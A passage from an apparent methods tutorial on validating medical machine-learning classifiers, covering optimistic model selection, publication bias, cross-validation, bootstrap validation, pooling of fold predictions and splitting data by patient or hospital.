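Nested cross-validation does not prevent an optimistic report if researchers choose among models outside it. Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, tried to distinguish people in their first psychotic episode from healthy people, using brain scans of 956 participants at five sites. Four algorithms, three kinds of brain measurement and five sites gave 60 accuracies, all from nested cross-validation. Most were between 50% and 70%. The two best, 70.5% and 70.2%, came from neural networks at two different sites. When the researchers applied each network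 to the other four sites, one scored between 50% and 61% and the other between 49% and 55%.

Reporting only the two best results would have matched what the researchers expected from earlier studies. Selection could have caused the drop, but so could the differences in scanners and populations between the sites.

### Choosing the metric and the validation scheme

The choice of metric can mislead even when the test set is so large that chance hardly matters. Bami, Behnampour and colleagues (2025), in *A New Flexible Train-Test Split Algorithm*, ran seven algorithms on three medical datasets, the largest with 10,000 COVID-19 patients. No algorithm found a useful signal in that dataset, and the highest AUC was 0.520. Yet the support-vector machine that achieved it also had an accuracy of 0.767 and an F1 score of 0.868. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions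 that are correct. If 76.7% of the patients belonged to one class, a program that put everybody in that class would get the same two scores. Bami and colleagues reported all the metrics and called the models poor, but a team that chose its metric after seeing the results could have reported only the F1 score of 87%.

Their study mainly compared ways of splitting data. For every algorithm they tried 25 schemes: a hold-out of 10% to 90% of the data in nine steps, k-fold cross-validation with k from 2 to 15, nested cross-validation and a repeated 70/30 split. In their tables, they list the highest-scoring scheme as the best. In the smallest dataset, with 161 leukaemia patients, a 10% hold-out gave the highest AUC for four of the seven algorithms. They conclude that a small test set can be the better choice when data are scarce, and that this challenges the usual preference for cross-validation.

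A validation scheme measures a pipeline's performance, so choosing the scheme with the highest score is like weighing a parcel on 25 scales and trusting the heaviest reading. Some schemes do train better models because they leave more patients for training, but this can't explain why the 10% hold-out scored higher than ten-fold cross-validation, because both train on about 145 of the 161 patients and estimate the same quantity.

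The hold-out and cross-validation schemes differ in how noisy their scores are. According to the published code, each hold-out score is the average of ten random splits. With a 10% hold-out, each split tests 17 patients, and about a third of the 161 patients are never tested. Each cross-validation score is the average of three repetitions, so every patient is tested three times. A noisier scheme has a better chance of producing the highest score, even if its scores are no higher on average. In the second dataset, which had 1,025 participants and thus less noise, no hold-out scheme gave the highest AUC for any algorithm.

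Ranking validation schemes by accuracy also leads to absurd advice. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had its highest accuracy on the leukaemia data (0.648) with 90% of the patients held out and only 16 used for training. A useful comparison of schemes needs a known true accuracy, from simulated data or a large reserve of patients, and should favour the scheme whose estimates come closest to it.

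### The results that reach print

Published accuracies can be too high even if every team tests its model only once, because journals and authors may publish only the significant results. Suppose that many teams study a disease for which every classifier has a true accuracy of 60%, and that only results significantly better than guessing at the usual 5% level are published. A study that tests 20 people, half of them sick, needs at least 15 correct labels, or 75%, to be published. A study that tests 100 people needs only 59.

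About one in eight of the small studies would pass, with an average accuracy of 78%. About six in ten of the larger studies would pass, with an average of 63%. A reader of the journals would see accuracy fall as samples grow, although the classifiers are equally good and no team has done anything wrong. The low results that would balance the high ones would remain unpublished.

Real data show how much a small study depends on luck to pass such a filter. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* reports an analysis that repeatedly drew smaller samples from one large collection of brain recordings. For autism and ADHD, the median sample size needed for 95% of the draws to show a significant difference between patients and healthy people was about 480, whereas studies in this field often have 20 to 30 people per group. The study compared group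 averages and did not test classifiers, but the filter works the same way on both.

White and colleagues found direct evidence that researchers aim for good numbers. Textbooks and papers often call an AUC acceptable, good or excellent when it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If researchers rework their analyses until they pass one of these thresholds, published AUCs should cluster just above it. White and colleagues searched more than 19 million PubMed abstracts and extracted 306,888 AUC values, nearly a third of which were confidence interval limits. They counted the AUC estimates in steps of 0.01 and compared the counts with a smooth curve. There were fewer estimates than expected from the curve just below 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and more just above.

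Chance and differences between patients cannot cause this pattern, because neither favours round numbers. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that does not select papers for impact or novelty, which suggests that authors cause it more than editors do. Authors may still decline to submit disappointing models to any journal, so the comparison does not rule out a file-drawer effect.

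The method can't show how much a particular AUC is inflated, and it misses inflation that doesn't cross a threshold, such as from 0.74 to 0.78. It also covers all kinds of prediction models, not only machine learning on small samples.

Reviews can add to this selection by including only the best models. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension*, a 2026 review of models that predict low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia, took the best-performing model from each study, 17 in all. Their AUCs on validation data ranged from 0.654 to 0.893, apart from one perfect score that the review treats separately, and the only model tested at a different institution had the lowest. *Risk prediction models for post-stroke cognitive impairment* also pooled only the best model when one group of patients had supplied several. In *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric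 populations*, 54 of the 62 studies that gave an accuracy or AUC reported more than 70% or 0.70, and few had tested their model on an independent sample. Pooling the best results narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the optimism that comes from selecting them.

### Smaller studies report higher accuracy

If selection is common, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones, because their estimates are noisier and selection inflates them more. Vabalas and colleagues found this pattern in 55 autism studies that used machine learning to separate two groups and reported accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in reported accuracy.

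The correlation was −0.64 in the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 in nine studies with other kinds of data. In the five motion-tracking studies it was −0.61, but five studies are too few to tell this from chance. The relationship also held when the researchers looked at each publication year separately, so a shift over time to larger samples and stricter methods does not fully explain it.

Other surveys agree on the direction but find weaker relationships. Varoquaux pooled several reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that reported accuracy generally fell with sample size. Depression was an exception in his data, but none of the depression studies had a large sample. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu that found correlations of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for ADHD. A 2026 review of small-vessel disease of the brain, *Risk prediction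 models for cognitive impairment*, found higher AUCs in studies with fewer than 200 patients.

Pooling different diseases can distort such a correlation, because diseases differ in how easy they are to detect and to recruit for. In *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, the correlation was −0.32 across all studies, −0.42 for autism, which was on the edge of significance, and practically zero (0.02) for schizophrenia. The survey by Vabalas and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers a single condition.

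The depression contest that supplied Flint and colleagues with their data scored every entry on people whose diagnoses the entrants did not know. That left little room for choosing a favourable split or metric, and journals' preferences played no part. All 49 teams reached accuracies between 60% and 65%, far below the 80% or more of the smaller studies. But the contest data came from two research projects and three scanner set-ups, while a small study often recruits at one hospital, so the gap could also be due to more varied patients in the contest.

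### Whether larger samples are harder to classify

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that small studies can report higher accuracy because their patients are more alike. Researchers running a small study can select similar patients, for instance people of the same age who have been ill for the same time. For a large study, they have to relax the criteria and recruit over a wider area. If schizophrenia affects different parts of the brain in different patients, the large study will contain several patterns, and no single model will fit them all. On this view, a small study's high accuracy is real, but it applies only to patients like those in the study.

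A simple model shows how differences among patients can lower accuracy. A classifier gives each person a score, and d is the distance between the average scores of patients and healthy people, divided by the standard deviation within each group. The accuracy is then Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so d = 2 gives 84%. Suppose the patients fall into two equal subgroups that share a fraction f of the relevant brain abnormalities. Then d shrinks by a factor of √((1 + f)/2). With no shared abnormalities, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, and more subgroups lower it further.

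Schnack and Kahn drew a curve from this model through published schizophrenia studies, whose highest accuracies fell from about 90% in small samples to below 70% in samples with more than 150 people per group. They describe the fit as an indication only, and the curve makes the extreme assumption that the subgroups have nothing in common (f = 0). They estimated the overlap between training and test samples in three published studies at about 0.6 for the two smaller ones and 0.95 for the largest. With f = 0.6, two subgroups would lower accuracy only from 84% to 81%. The comparison is loose, because overlap between two samples is not the same as overlap between subgroups of one sample, but it suggests that the curve attributes too much of the fall in accuracy to heterogeneity.

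Schnack and Kahn's other evidence fits both explanations. Accuracy in Alzheimer's disease stays high even in very large samples, which they attribute to the more precise definition of the disease. Selective publication would produce the same pattern, because a classifier that is truly 90% accurate will nearly always beat chance on 20 people, so few results go unpublished, and luck can add at most ten points. Two models trained on small samples lost more than ten points of accuracy on new patients, while one trained on about 120 people per group lost only one. Varied training data would produce that pattern, but so would lucky results that did not repeat. Schnack and Kahn accept that noise, combined with the low chance of publishing poor results, may contribute.

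Varoquaux notes that few studies have run the same pipeline on large mixed groups and small uniform ones. He names one exception, by Abraham and colleagues, in which pooling data from several sites improved the prediction of autism, a very heterogeneous condition. This counts against heterogeneity as a general explanation, though it is one study of one condition. Vieira and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy with sample size across their five sites, but those samples had 142 to 222 people, too narrow a range to settle the matter.

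Resampling experiments by Flint and colleagues come closer to separating the two causes. Their small samples came from one large pool and were on average no more uniform than the large ones, yet some still gave accuracies of up to 95%. Chance alone can therefore produce the high accuracies in the literature. It does not explain why reported accuracy falls as sample size grows, because the small samples did no better on average than the large ones. That fall requires either selection of high results or the more uniform patients of real small studies, which random draws from one pool do not reproduce.

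Funnel plots, the standard check for publication bias, cannot show whether small studies report higher accuracy because poor results went unpublished or because their patients were easier to classify. They plot each study's result against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap among the poor results suggests that some studies are missing. Vieira and colleagues found such a gap for schizophrenia studies based on structural brain scans (p = 0.013), although an earlier analysis that combined several types of scan had not. But if small studies do have patients who are easier to classify, the plot will be lopsided even when every study is published.

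Overfitting can have the same effect. The 2026 review *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* reports strong asymmetry in the AUCs of models for a facial pain disorder, but these AUCs come from the training data and are most inflated when samples are small. *Exploratory analysis of predictive models in the field of myelitis*, a review of models for inflammation of the spinal cord, found no significant asymmetry, but it plotted only eight studies.

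*Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* discusses the possibility that large psychiatric datasets also give low accuracies because diagnoses and brain measurements are unreliable. This would limit accuracy in small studies too, unless they measure and diagnose more carefully than large ones. If they don't, an accuracy of 90% from 40 people is harder to believe.

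## Replacing the single split with cross-validation

Cross-validation and the bootstrap give less noisy accuracy estimates than a single split, but they require training more models and deciding how to combine the results.

### A test set with one sick patient

The test set of 18 people with one positive case comes from a longer teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, which uses made-up numbers. In the example, 20 of 120 people have the disease, and a logistic regression on 20 measurements is used to predict who has it. The model has no settings to tune, so only how the patients are split can change the result.

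One version of the study holds out 18 people, a random 15%, and repeats this 20 times. The accuracy is 77.8% twice, 83.3% five times, 88.9% eight times and 94.4% five times. A team that ran only one split would have a one in four chance of publishing 94.4%. The other version runs stratified five-fold cross-validation 20 times, and its accuracies are all between 85.8% and 90.8%.

| Result | Sick people found | Healthy people recognised | Accuracy |
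|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 20 hold-outs | 3 of 5 | 11 of 13 | 77.8% |
| Best of 20 hold-outs | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 94.4% |
| Typical run of five-fold cross-validation | 12 of 20 | 94 of 100 | 88.3% |

The test set in the best hold-out contained only one sick person, whom the model happened to identify. If it had missed them, its sensitivity would have been 0% instead of 100%, but its accuracy would still have been 88.9%. About 15% of random 18-person test sets drawn from these 120 people would contain at most one sick person.

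Average accuracy hardly differs between the hold-outs and cross-validation (87.8% and 88.3%), but the standard deviation falls from 5.3 points to 1.2. Cross-validation also gives a usable estimate of sensitivity, with a range of 50% to 65% compared with 25% to 100% in the hold-outs. The model misses eight of the 20 sick people, and its accuracy is only five points above the 83.3% that a program would get by calling everybody healthy. A team with only the 94.4% result could not know this.

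### Stratified k-fold cross-validation, once and repeated

*Stratified* folds all contain the same share of sick people as the whole dataset, or as near to it as the numbers allow. For the 120 people and k = 5, the procedure is:

1. List the 20 sick and the 100 healthy people separately, and shuffle each list with a recorded seed.
2. Deal both lists into five folds, so that each fold gets 4 sick and 20 healthy people.
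3. Set the first fold aside and run the whole pipeline, from preprocessing to the final fit, on the other 96 people.
4. Score the 24 people in the first fold with this model. Save each score with the person's diagnosis and fold number.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other four folds, starting the pipeline afresh each time. Everybody now has one score from a model that did not learn from them.
6. Calculate accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC from the saved scores.
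7. Train the final model on all 120 people. The five temporary models have no further use.

If people contributed several recordings each, step 2 has to split the data by person, not by recording. Any tuning belongs inside step 3.

Five-fold cross-validation needs only five fits and leaves 4 sick people in each test fold. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on more people but leaves only 2 sick people per fold, so the sensitivity within a fold can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The number of folds cannot exceed the number of people in the smaller class, or some folds will have nobody from it. Five and ten are the usual choices, and Collins and colleagues warn against trying several numbers of folds and picking the one that gives the best result.

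Repeated cross-validation adds an outer loop:

1. Carry out steps 1 to 6 with one seed.
2. Change only the seed and carry them out again, for a number of repetitions fixed in advance.
3. Report the average over the repetitions, with the lowest and highest result.

With repetition, an unlucky assignment of patients to folds has little influence on the average. Repetition leaves the training size and the number of sick people per fold unchanged, but it multiplies the number of model fits, so twenty repetitions of five folds take 100 fits. Baygin and colleagues recommend repeated stratified five-fold cross-validation as the default below 100 independent patients, and five or ten folds with repetition from 100 to 1,000. Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, writes that ten-fold cross-validation needs about 100 repetitions to match the bootstrap, which means 1,000 fits.

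### Leave-one-out cross-validation

With as many folds as patients, each test fold contains one person:

1. Take one person out and run the whole pipeline on the other 119.
2. Score that person with the resulting model and save the score.
3. Put the person back, and repeat steps 1 and 2 for everybody else.
4. Calculate the results from the 120 saved scores.

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses training sets almost as large as the final model's. It involves no random division, so nobody can search for a seed that gives a better result. With 120 people, it requires 120 fits. Ordinary linear regression needs only one, because the error for each omitted person equals their error in the full fit divided by 1 − h, where h is the person's leverage, a measure of how strongly their own data pull the fit towards them. Most pipelines have no such formula and need all 120 fits.

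Leave-one-out's extra fits do not necessarily give a better estimate. Baygin and colleagues simulated 100 studies with 40 sick and 40 healthy people each and compared leave-one-out with stratified ten-fold cross-validation, which needs one-eighth as many fits at that size. For linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that changes little when one person is removed from the data, the true accuracy was 75.5%. Leave-one-out averaged 75.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between studies, and ten-fold averaged 75.3% with 6.0 points. For an unpruned decision tree, which can change completely when one person is removed, the averages were 66.4% and 66.0%, and leave-one-out varied more between studies (a standard deviation of 8.8 points against 7.5).

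The standard deviations of 5.5 to 8.8 points between studies also show how much uncertainty remains even after a correct cross-validation.

### Bootstrap validation

The optimism correction that Collins and colleagues recommend comes down to three steps:

1. Run the whole pipeline on all 120 people and score the model on the same 120.
2. Draw 120 people with replacement, run the whole pipeline again on them, and record how much better the new model scores on this sample than on the original 120. Repeat this many times.
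3. Subtract the average difference from the score in step 1.

Collins and colleagues report that 200 bootstrap samples already give a precise estimate of the optimism, but advise at least 500 because the extra computation now takes little time. Each bootstrap model is tested on the original 120 people, so every test includes all 20 sick people instead of the two in a test fold. For a regression model, the bootstrap can also estimate how far the predicted risks are too extreme, and the analyst can correct the model by shrinking its coefficients by that factor.

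In their simulation on trauma patients, the bootstrap came closer than a split to the true AUC of a logistic regression. The method can fail badly for a flexible model, because each bootstrap model is tested on the original 120 people, who include everyone it was trained on. Suppose a program memorises the diagnoses of its training patients and guesses for everybody else. On the hospital team's data, with 60 sick and 60 healthy people, its true accuracy is 50%, but it scores 100% in step 1 and 100% on every bootstrap sample. When tested on the original 120 people, it labels the roughly 76 who were in the bootstrap sample correctly and guesses right for about 22 of the other 44, for a total of 98 of 120, or 82%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, and the corrected accuracy is 82% instead of 50%.

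The version of the bootstrap that tests each model only on the people left out of its draw avoids this problem. It would estimate the memorising program's accuracy at its true 50%, though it tends to underrate the final model because each tested model trains on fewer distinct people. For random forests and other methods that fit their training data almost perfectly, this version or cross-validation is the safer choice.

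For the example with 20 sick people among 120, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Fits | People training each model | Sick people in each test fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 80/20 split, stratified | 1 | 96 | 4, and the other 16 never tested |
| Five-fold | 5 | 96 | 4 |
| Ten-fold | 10 | 108 | 2 |
| Five-fold, 20 repetitions | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 120 | 119 | 0 or 1 |
| Bootstrap, 500 samples, tested on those left out | 500 | about 76 different people | about 7 |

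### Pooling the predictions or averaging the folds

After cross-validation, a team can *pool* all the saved predictions and calculate one figure, or calculate a figure for each fold and *average* the results. For accuracy, the two methods agree when the folds are the same size but can differ when they are not. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy is 90% in a fold of 10 people and 80% in a fold of 90, so the average is 85% but the pooled accuracy is 81%.

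The choice between averaging and pooling matters more for the AUC, which compares the scores of sick and healthy people in pairs. The example has 20 × 100 = 2,000 such pairs. Averaging over five folds uses only the 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 pairs within folds, and averaging over ten uses 200. Pooling uses all 2,000, but in most of them different models scored the two people. If those models are calibrated differently, the comparison means little.

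Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, showed that pooling predictions across folds can bias the AUC downward. Most classifiers' scores depend on how common the disease is in the training data. When a fold happens to contain more sick people, fewer remain for training, so everyone in that fold tends to score lower than people in other folds. In their simulations of ten-fold cross-validation on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, the pooled AUC could fall below 0.3.

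Leave-one-out is the extreme case. When a sick person is left out of the example dataset, 19 of the remaining 119 people are sick, or 16.0%. When a healthy person is left out, 20 of 119 are sick, or 16.8%. A model that finds nothing useful in the measurements predicts this base rate for the person left out, so every sick person gets 16.0% and every healthy person gets 16.8%. The pooled AUC is then 0, the worst possible score, when it should be 0.5. In a dataset with 60 sick and 60 healthy people, a program that always predicts the more common diagnosis in its training data has an accuracy of 0, because leaving a person out makes the other diagnosis more common.

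Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data. Logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.23 under leave-one-out, whereas random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which move less towards the base rate, had 0.48. The bias is largest where the signal is weak. Austin and colleagues propose removing one random training patient of the opposite class to the held-out patient in each round, so that the share of sick people in the training data never changes. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gain was much smaller for four published medical models, for instance from 0.692 to 0.697 for a test that predicts preterm birth from vaginal bacteria.

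Stratification removes this bias when every fold has exactly the same proportion of sick people. In the simulations of Austin and colleagues, test folds of five people gave a correct average AUC of 0.50 when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the people were sick. The average fell below 0.45 for shares such as 10% or 30%, which don't give a whole number of sick people in a fold of five. This probably explains why other studies disagree about pooling. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* reports that pooling and averaging performed similarly in preliminary experiments. *A strategy to build and validate a prognostic biomarker model* found them almost equal when every fold had the same number of patients with the outcome, but found pooled estimates too low when the numbers differed.

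Parker and colleagues recommend averaging, but *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that in small datasets it makes the AUC noisy, and that the number of patients in the smaller class limits the number of folds. The paper proposes instead leaving out one sick and one healthy person at a time and checking whether the model ranks them correctly. This uses all 2,000 pairs and never compares scores from different models, but it requires 2,000 fits. For most teams, the choice of method won't matter if they use exactly stratified five-fold cross-validation, but a paper should still name the method it used.

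### One hundred seeds on two heart-imaging datasets

Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, measured how much these methods reduce the dependence on the seed. Their main dataset, from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, covered 715 patients who had undergone a scan of blood flow to the heart. Removing incomplete records left 681. The models used 30 features to predict which patients needed a procedure to restore blood flow, and 373 did. The other dataset, from one centre of an international registry, had 27 features and 2,691 patients, 522 of whom suffered a major cardiac event.

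On both datasets, they ran four classifiers: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, a random forest, and Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities. They evaluated each one with a 50/50 split, a 70/30 split, ten-fold cross-validation, ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, and a bootstrap with 500 samples that tested on the people left out. All splits and folds were stratified. They then repeated everything with 100 seeds and recorded the lowest and highest AUC. The results for logistic regression were:

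| Method | 681 patients: lowest to highest AUC | Middle of the range | 2,691 patients: lowest to highest AUC | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 split | 0.739–0.833 | 0.786 | 0.767–0.816 | 0.792 |
| 70/30 split | 0.726–0.853 | 0.790 | 0.756–0.834 | 0.795 |
| Ten-fold | 0.783–0.802 | 0.793 | 0.787–0.797 | 0.792 |
| Ten-fold, ten repetitions | 0.791–0.797 | 0.794 | 0.792–0.795 | 0.794 |
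| Bootstrap | 0.778–0.783 | 0.781 | 0.788–0.792 | 0.790 |

The middle of the AUC range barely changes between methods, so the single split was not optimistic on average. In the smaller dataset, however, the width of the range falls from 0.127 for a 70/30 split to 0.019 for ten-fold cross-validation and 0.006 for repeated ten-fold cross-validation. A team that searched 100 seeds for the best 70/30 split could have reported an AUC 0.06 above the middle of the range, whereas the same search with ten-fold cross-validation would have gained 0.01. The bootstrap figures are slightly lower, which is consistent with the bootstrap's smaller effective training set.

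The other classifiers followed the same pattern, and the range from the 70/30 split was widest for naive Bayes on the smaller dataset (0.687 to 0.850). Selecting ten features or filling in missing values instead of deleting records left the ranges similar. Leave-one-out, which does not depend on a random seed, gave estimates close to those of the other resampling methods.

The middle of the range did shift for naive Bayes on the larger dataset, from about 0.75 with the 70/30 split to about 0.72 with ten-fold cross-validation, probably because Singh and colleagues pooled the predictions from the folds. Their bootstrap results support this explanation. The average AUCs across the 500 samples were between 0.741 and 0.747, but the confidence interval they calculated from the pooled predictions was 0.694 to 0.698. Pooling compares scores across models, and it lowered the AUC by about 0.05 for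 the same models and patients.

Singh and colleagues emphasise that the best and worst splits differed significantly, while the best and worst cross-validation runs did not. These tests add little because they treat the two extremes of 100 results as independent studies. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution differ by about five standard deviations on average. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.03 for an AUC from about 205 test patients, so chance would put the extremes up to about 0.15 apart, and the observed difference was 0.127. Two cross-validation runs predict the same 681 patients, so they cannot differ nearly as much as the independent studies the test assumes.

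The narrow confidence interval from repeated cross-validation is not a margin of error for new patients. The interval was about 0.07 wide (0.769 to 0.835) for a single ten-fold run but only 0.02 wide for ten repetitions, because the researchers pooled ten predictions per patient and treated the 681 patients as 6,810.

Computing time was not an obstacle. With a random forest on the smaller dataset, a single split took 1.6 seconds, ten-fold cross-validation 3.8 seconds, ten repetitions 26 seconds, leave-one-out 114 seconds and the bootstrap 125 seconds.

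### Why reviews disagree about which method gives higher results

Singh and colleagues applied every method to the same patients. Reviews compare studies that used different methods on different patients, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Flint and colleagues cite a review by Kambeitz and colleagues for the finding that studies with a hold-out report higher accuracy than studies with ten-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Depression* (Kambeitz, Cabral and colleagues, 2017) reports a narrower result. Across 33 samples, studies that used two-fold cross-validation (training on one half of the patients, testing on the other, then swapping the halves) had higher sensitivity than studies that used leave-one-out (p = 0.035), but specificity did not differ. The evidence is weak because this was one of several comparisons and covered few studies.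 The difference in sensitivity is also the opposite of what training size would predict, since two-fold models learn from only half of the patients.

In *Machine learning and MRI-based diagnostic models for ADHD*, Zhang-James, Razavi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 55 brain-imaging studies. The 16 that used k-fold and the 17 that used leave-one-out cross-validation reported clearly higher accuracies than the 23 that used a held-out test set. The reviewers conclude that cross-validation inflates performance and point out that each test patient serves as a training patient in the other rounds. That reuse alone does not make the accuracy estimate too high, because the model that scores a patient was not trained on that patient.

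The datasets better explain the difference in accuracy. All but one of the 23 hold-out studies used public contest data on 776 young people from eight sites. The organisers withheld a test set during development, and the winning team reached 61% accuracy. Many of the cross-validation studies were small, and among those that used leave-one-out, accuracy fell as the training sample grew. The review therefore compares a large, varied dataset with many small ones, but attributes the difference to the validation method.

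Both findings can be true because neither method inherently gives higher accuracy. Selective publication inflates results most for small hold-out sets, while feature selection or tuning on all the data inflates cross-validated results, as in the noise experiment by Vabalas and colleagues. A review will find higher figures for whichever method its included studies used more carelessly or on patients who were easier to classify. Only a comparison on the same data can separate these causes. In the comparison by Singh and colleagues, the methods agreed for most classifiers.

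### The case against splitting at all

Several prominent statisticians think that researchers should stop splitting small datasets at random. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, gives the example of a study that predicted relapse in 54 patients with leukaemia. It used 44 patients for training and 10 for testing, and the model perfectly separated the three test patients who relapsed from the seven who did not. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 test sets of this size to see how often luck would produce a perfect result:

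| True AUC of the model | Perfect score with 3 relapses among 10 patients | Worse than chance with 3 relapses among 10 patients | Range holding 95% of results with 100 events among 333 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 15% | 0.64–0.76 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% | 0.75–0.85 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1% | 0.86–0.93 |

Steyerberg calls validation on three events "merely window-dressing" and asks for at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. A 20% test set would include 100 sick patients only if the whole dataset had at least 500. If one person in six is sick, as in Baygin and colleagues' example, the dataset would need 3,000 patients.

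Collins and colleagues add that random splitting harms the model as well as the test, because the model learns from fewer patients. They also argue that splitting is unnecessary once the dataset is large enough for it to work, because the model then has little optimism left to detect. Steyerberg applies the same reasoning to datasets with more than 100,000 events and fewer than 100 predictors, but describes splitting there as inefficient and harmless.

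Harrell regards splits as unstable below about 20,000 subjects, or fewer when the signal is strong. His threshold is higher than Steyerberg's because he asks whether a split estimates performance as accurately as resampling does, while Steyerberg asks whether the test set is large enough to be informative. Harrell also objects that a split validates only one of the models the procedure could have produced. If feature selection picks different features in each bootstrap sample, the choice of features is unreliable, which a single split cannot reveal.

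### When a locked test set is worth its cost

Harrell's objection becomes an argument for splitting when someone has to approve one particular model, because an untouched test set directly measures that model's performance, as long as the team does not refit the model afterwards.

The claim that large datasets need no test set also depends on the kind of model. It holds for a regression with a few dozen predictors, which cannot memorise 100,000 patients. A neural network with millions of parameters may be able to, and its performance on its training data is then a poor guide to its performance on new patients. Collins and colleagues accept a split for such models for a different reason, that training them hundreds of times would take too long. They also accept one when law or policy prevents two hospitals from combining their data. In both cases they want very large development and test sets.

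Baygin and colleagues advise a locked test set for models that take a lot of computation to train when the data include more than 10,000 independent patients. They consider a hold-out reasonable from about 1,000 patients if it contains enough cases of each class. They give more weight to the number of cases in the test set than to the percentage of data held out. A fifth of 120 patients is 24 people, while a fifth of 100,000 is 20,000, which is enough to measure accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point.

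A locked test set can also protect against the researchers' own choices. Harrell argues against splitting, with one exception for a test sample held by another researcher, because the team then cannot try a new split after a disappointing result. The contests on schizophrenia, depression and ADHD worked this way. Flint and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their models so that other groups can test them on their own patients, which would create large test sets without sharing medical data.

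The two sides agree on most practical cases. For the hospital team with 120 patients, both would recommend developing the model on all of them and estimating its performance by resampling. The statisticians also want a test on new patients, but in a later study, so that no patients are held out from development. If half of the new patients are sick, as in the original dataset, the team would need 200 to meet Steyerberg's minimum.

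## Splitting by patient and by hospital

Cross-validation and a locked test set give a fair estimate of accuracy only if the test cases are new to the model in the same way as the cases it will be used on. If a clinic wants to diagnose people it has never measured, no one's data can be in both the training and test sets. If other hospitals will use the model, the test patients should come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

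Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argued for this rule in a study of diagnosis with smartphones and wearable sensors. For the most common uses it works out as follows:

| Use of the model | What is new | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing people with no earlier data | The person | All data from the test people |
| Following a patient who already has data | The date | The patient's later records |
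| Installing the model in another hospital | The hospital | All patients of the test hospital |
| Using another scanner or microphone | The device | All recordings from the test device |

Splitting by patient and splitting by hospital can each be done as a single hold-out or as a form of cross-validation. Baygin and colleagues warn that repeating a split made at the wrong level cannot fix it.

In the hospital team's dataset, each of the 120 people supplied one row, so a random split of the rows was also a split of the people. Suppose each person had made five voice recordings, 600 in all, and the team had split the recordings at random for five-fold cross-validation. For each test recording, an average of 3.2 of the same person's other four recordings would be in the training data. Fewer than two test recordings in a thousand would come from a person with no recordings in the training data.

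### How a model learns people instead of the disease

Saeb and colleagues explain the problem with four imaginary people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is measured ten times, always at the same speed. If the measurements are split at random, a test value of 0.4 has up to nine identical values in the training data, all labelled healthy, and the model is right every time. If the test set contains only people absent from the training data, the model can only learn that patients tend to walk more slowly, so it misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient. Its accuracy is then about 50%.

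Real sensor data often identify people just as reliably. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* trained classifiers to identify participants from movement data, and with a record-level split they identified every participant correctly. Since each participant has one diagnosis, a model that can identify a participant can get the diagnosis from that person's training records.

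Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test for this effect:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all records of one person still share a label.
2. Split the records at random, train the model and calculate its AUC on the test records.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the results with the AUC for the real diagnoses.

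After shuffling, the labels contain no information about the disease, so a model that learned nothing about individual patients would have an AUC of about 0.5. Any AUC above that comes from recognising patients.

The researchers applied the test to recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For 11 patients and 11 healthy people with at least 100 voice recordings each, the AUCs for shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the high score was no evidence that the model had detected the disease. For data from a finger-tapping task, the AUC for the real diagnoses was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, which means the model had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The shuffled AUCs fell as the researchers added more people, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger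 group.

The test works only if each patient has a single label, so it can't be used on a dataset in which the same patient is sometimes mildly and sometimes severely ill.

### The first measurements

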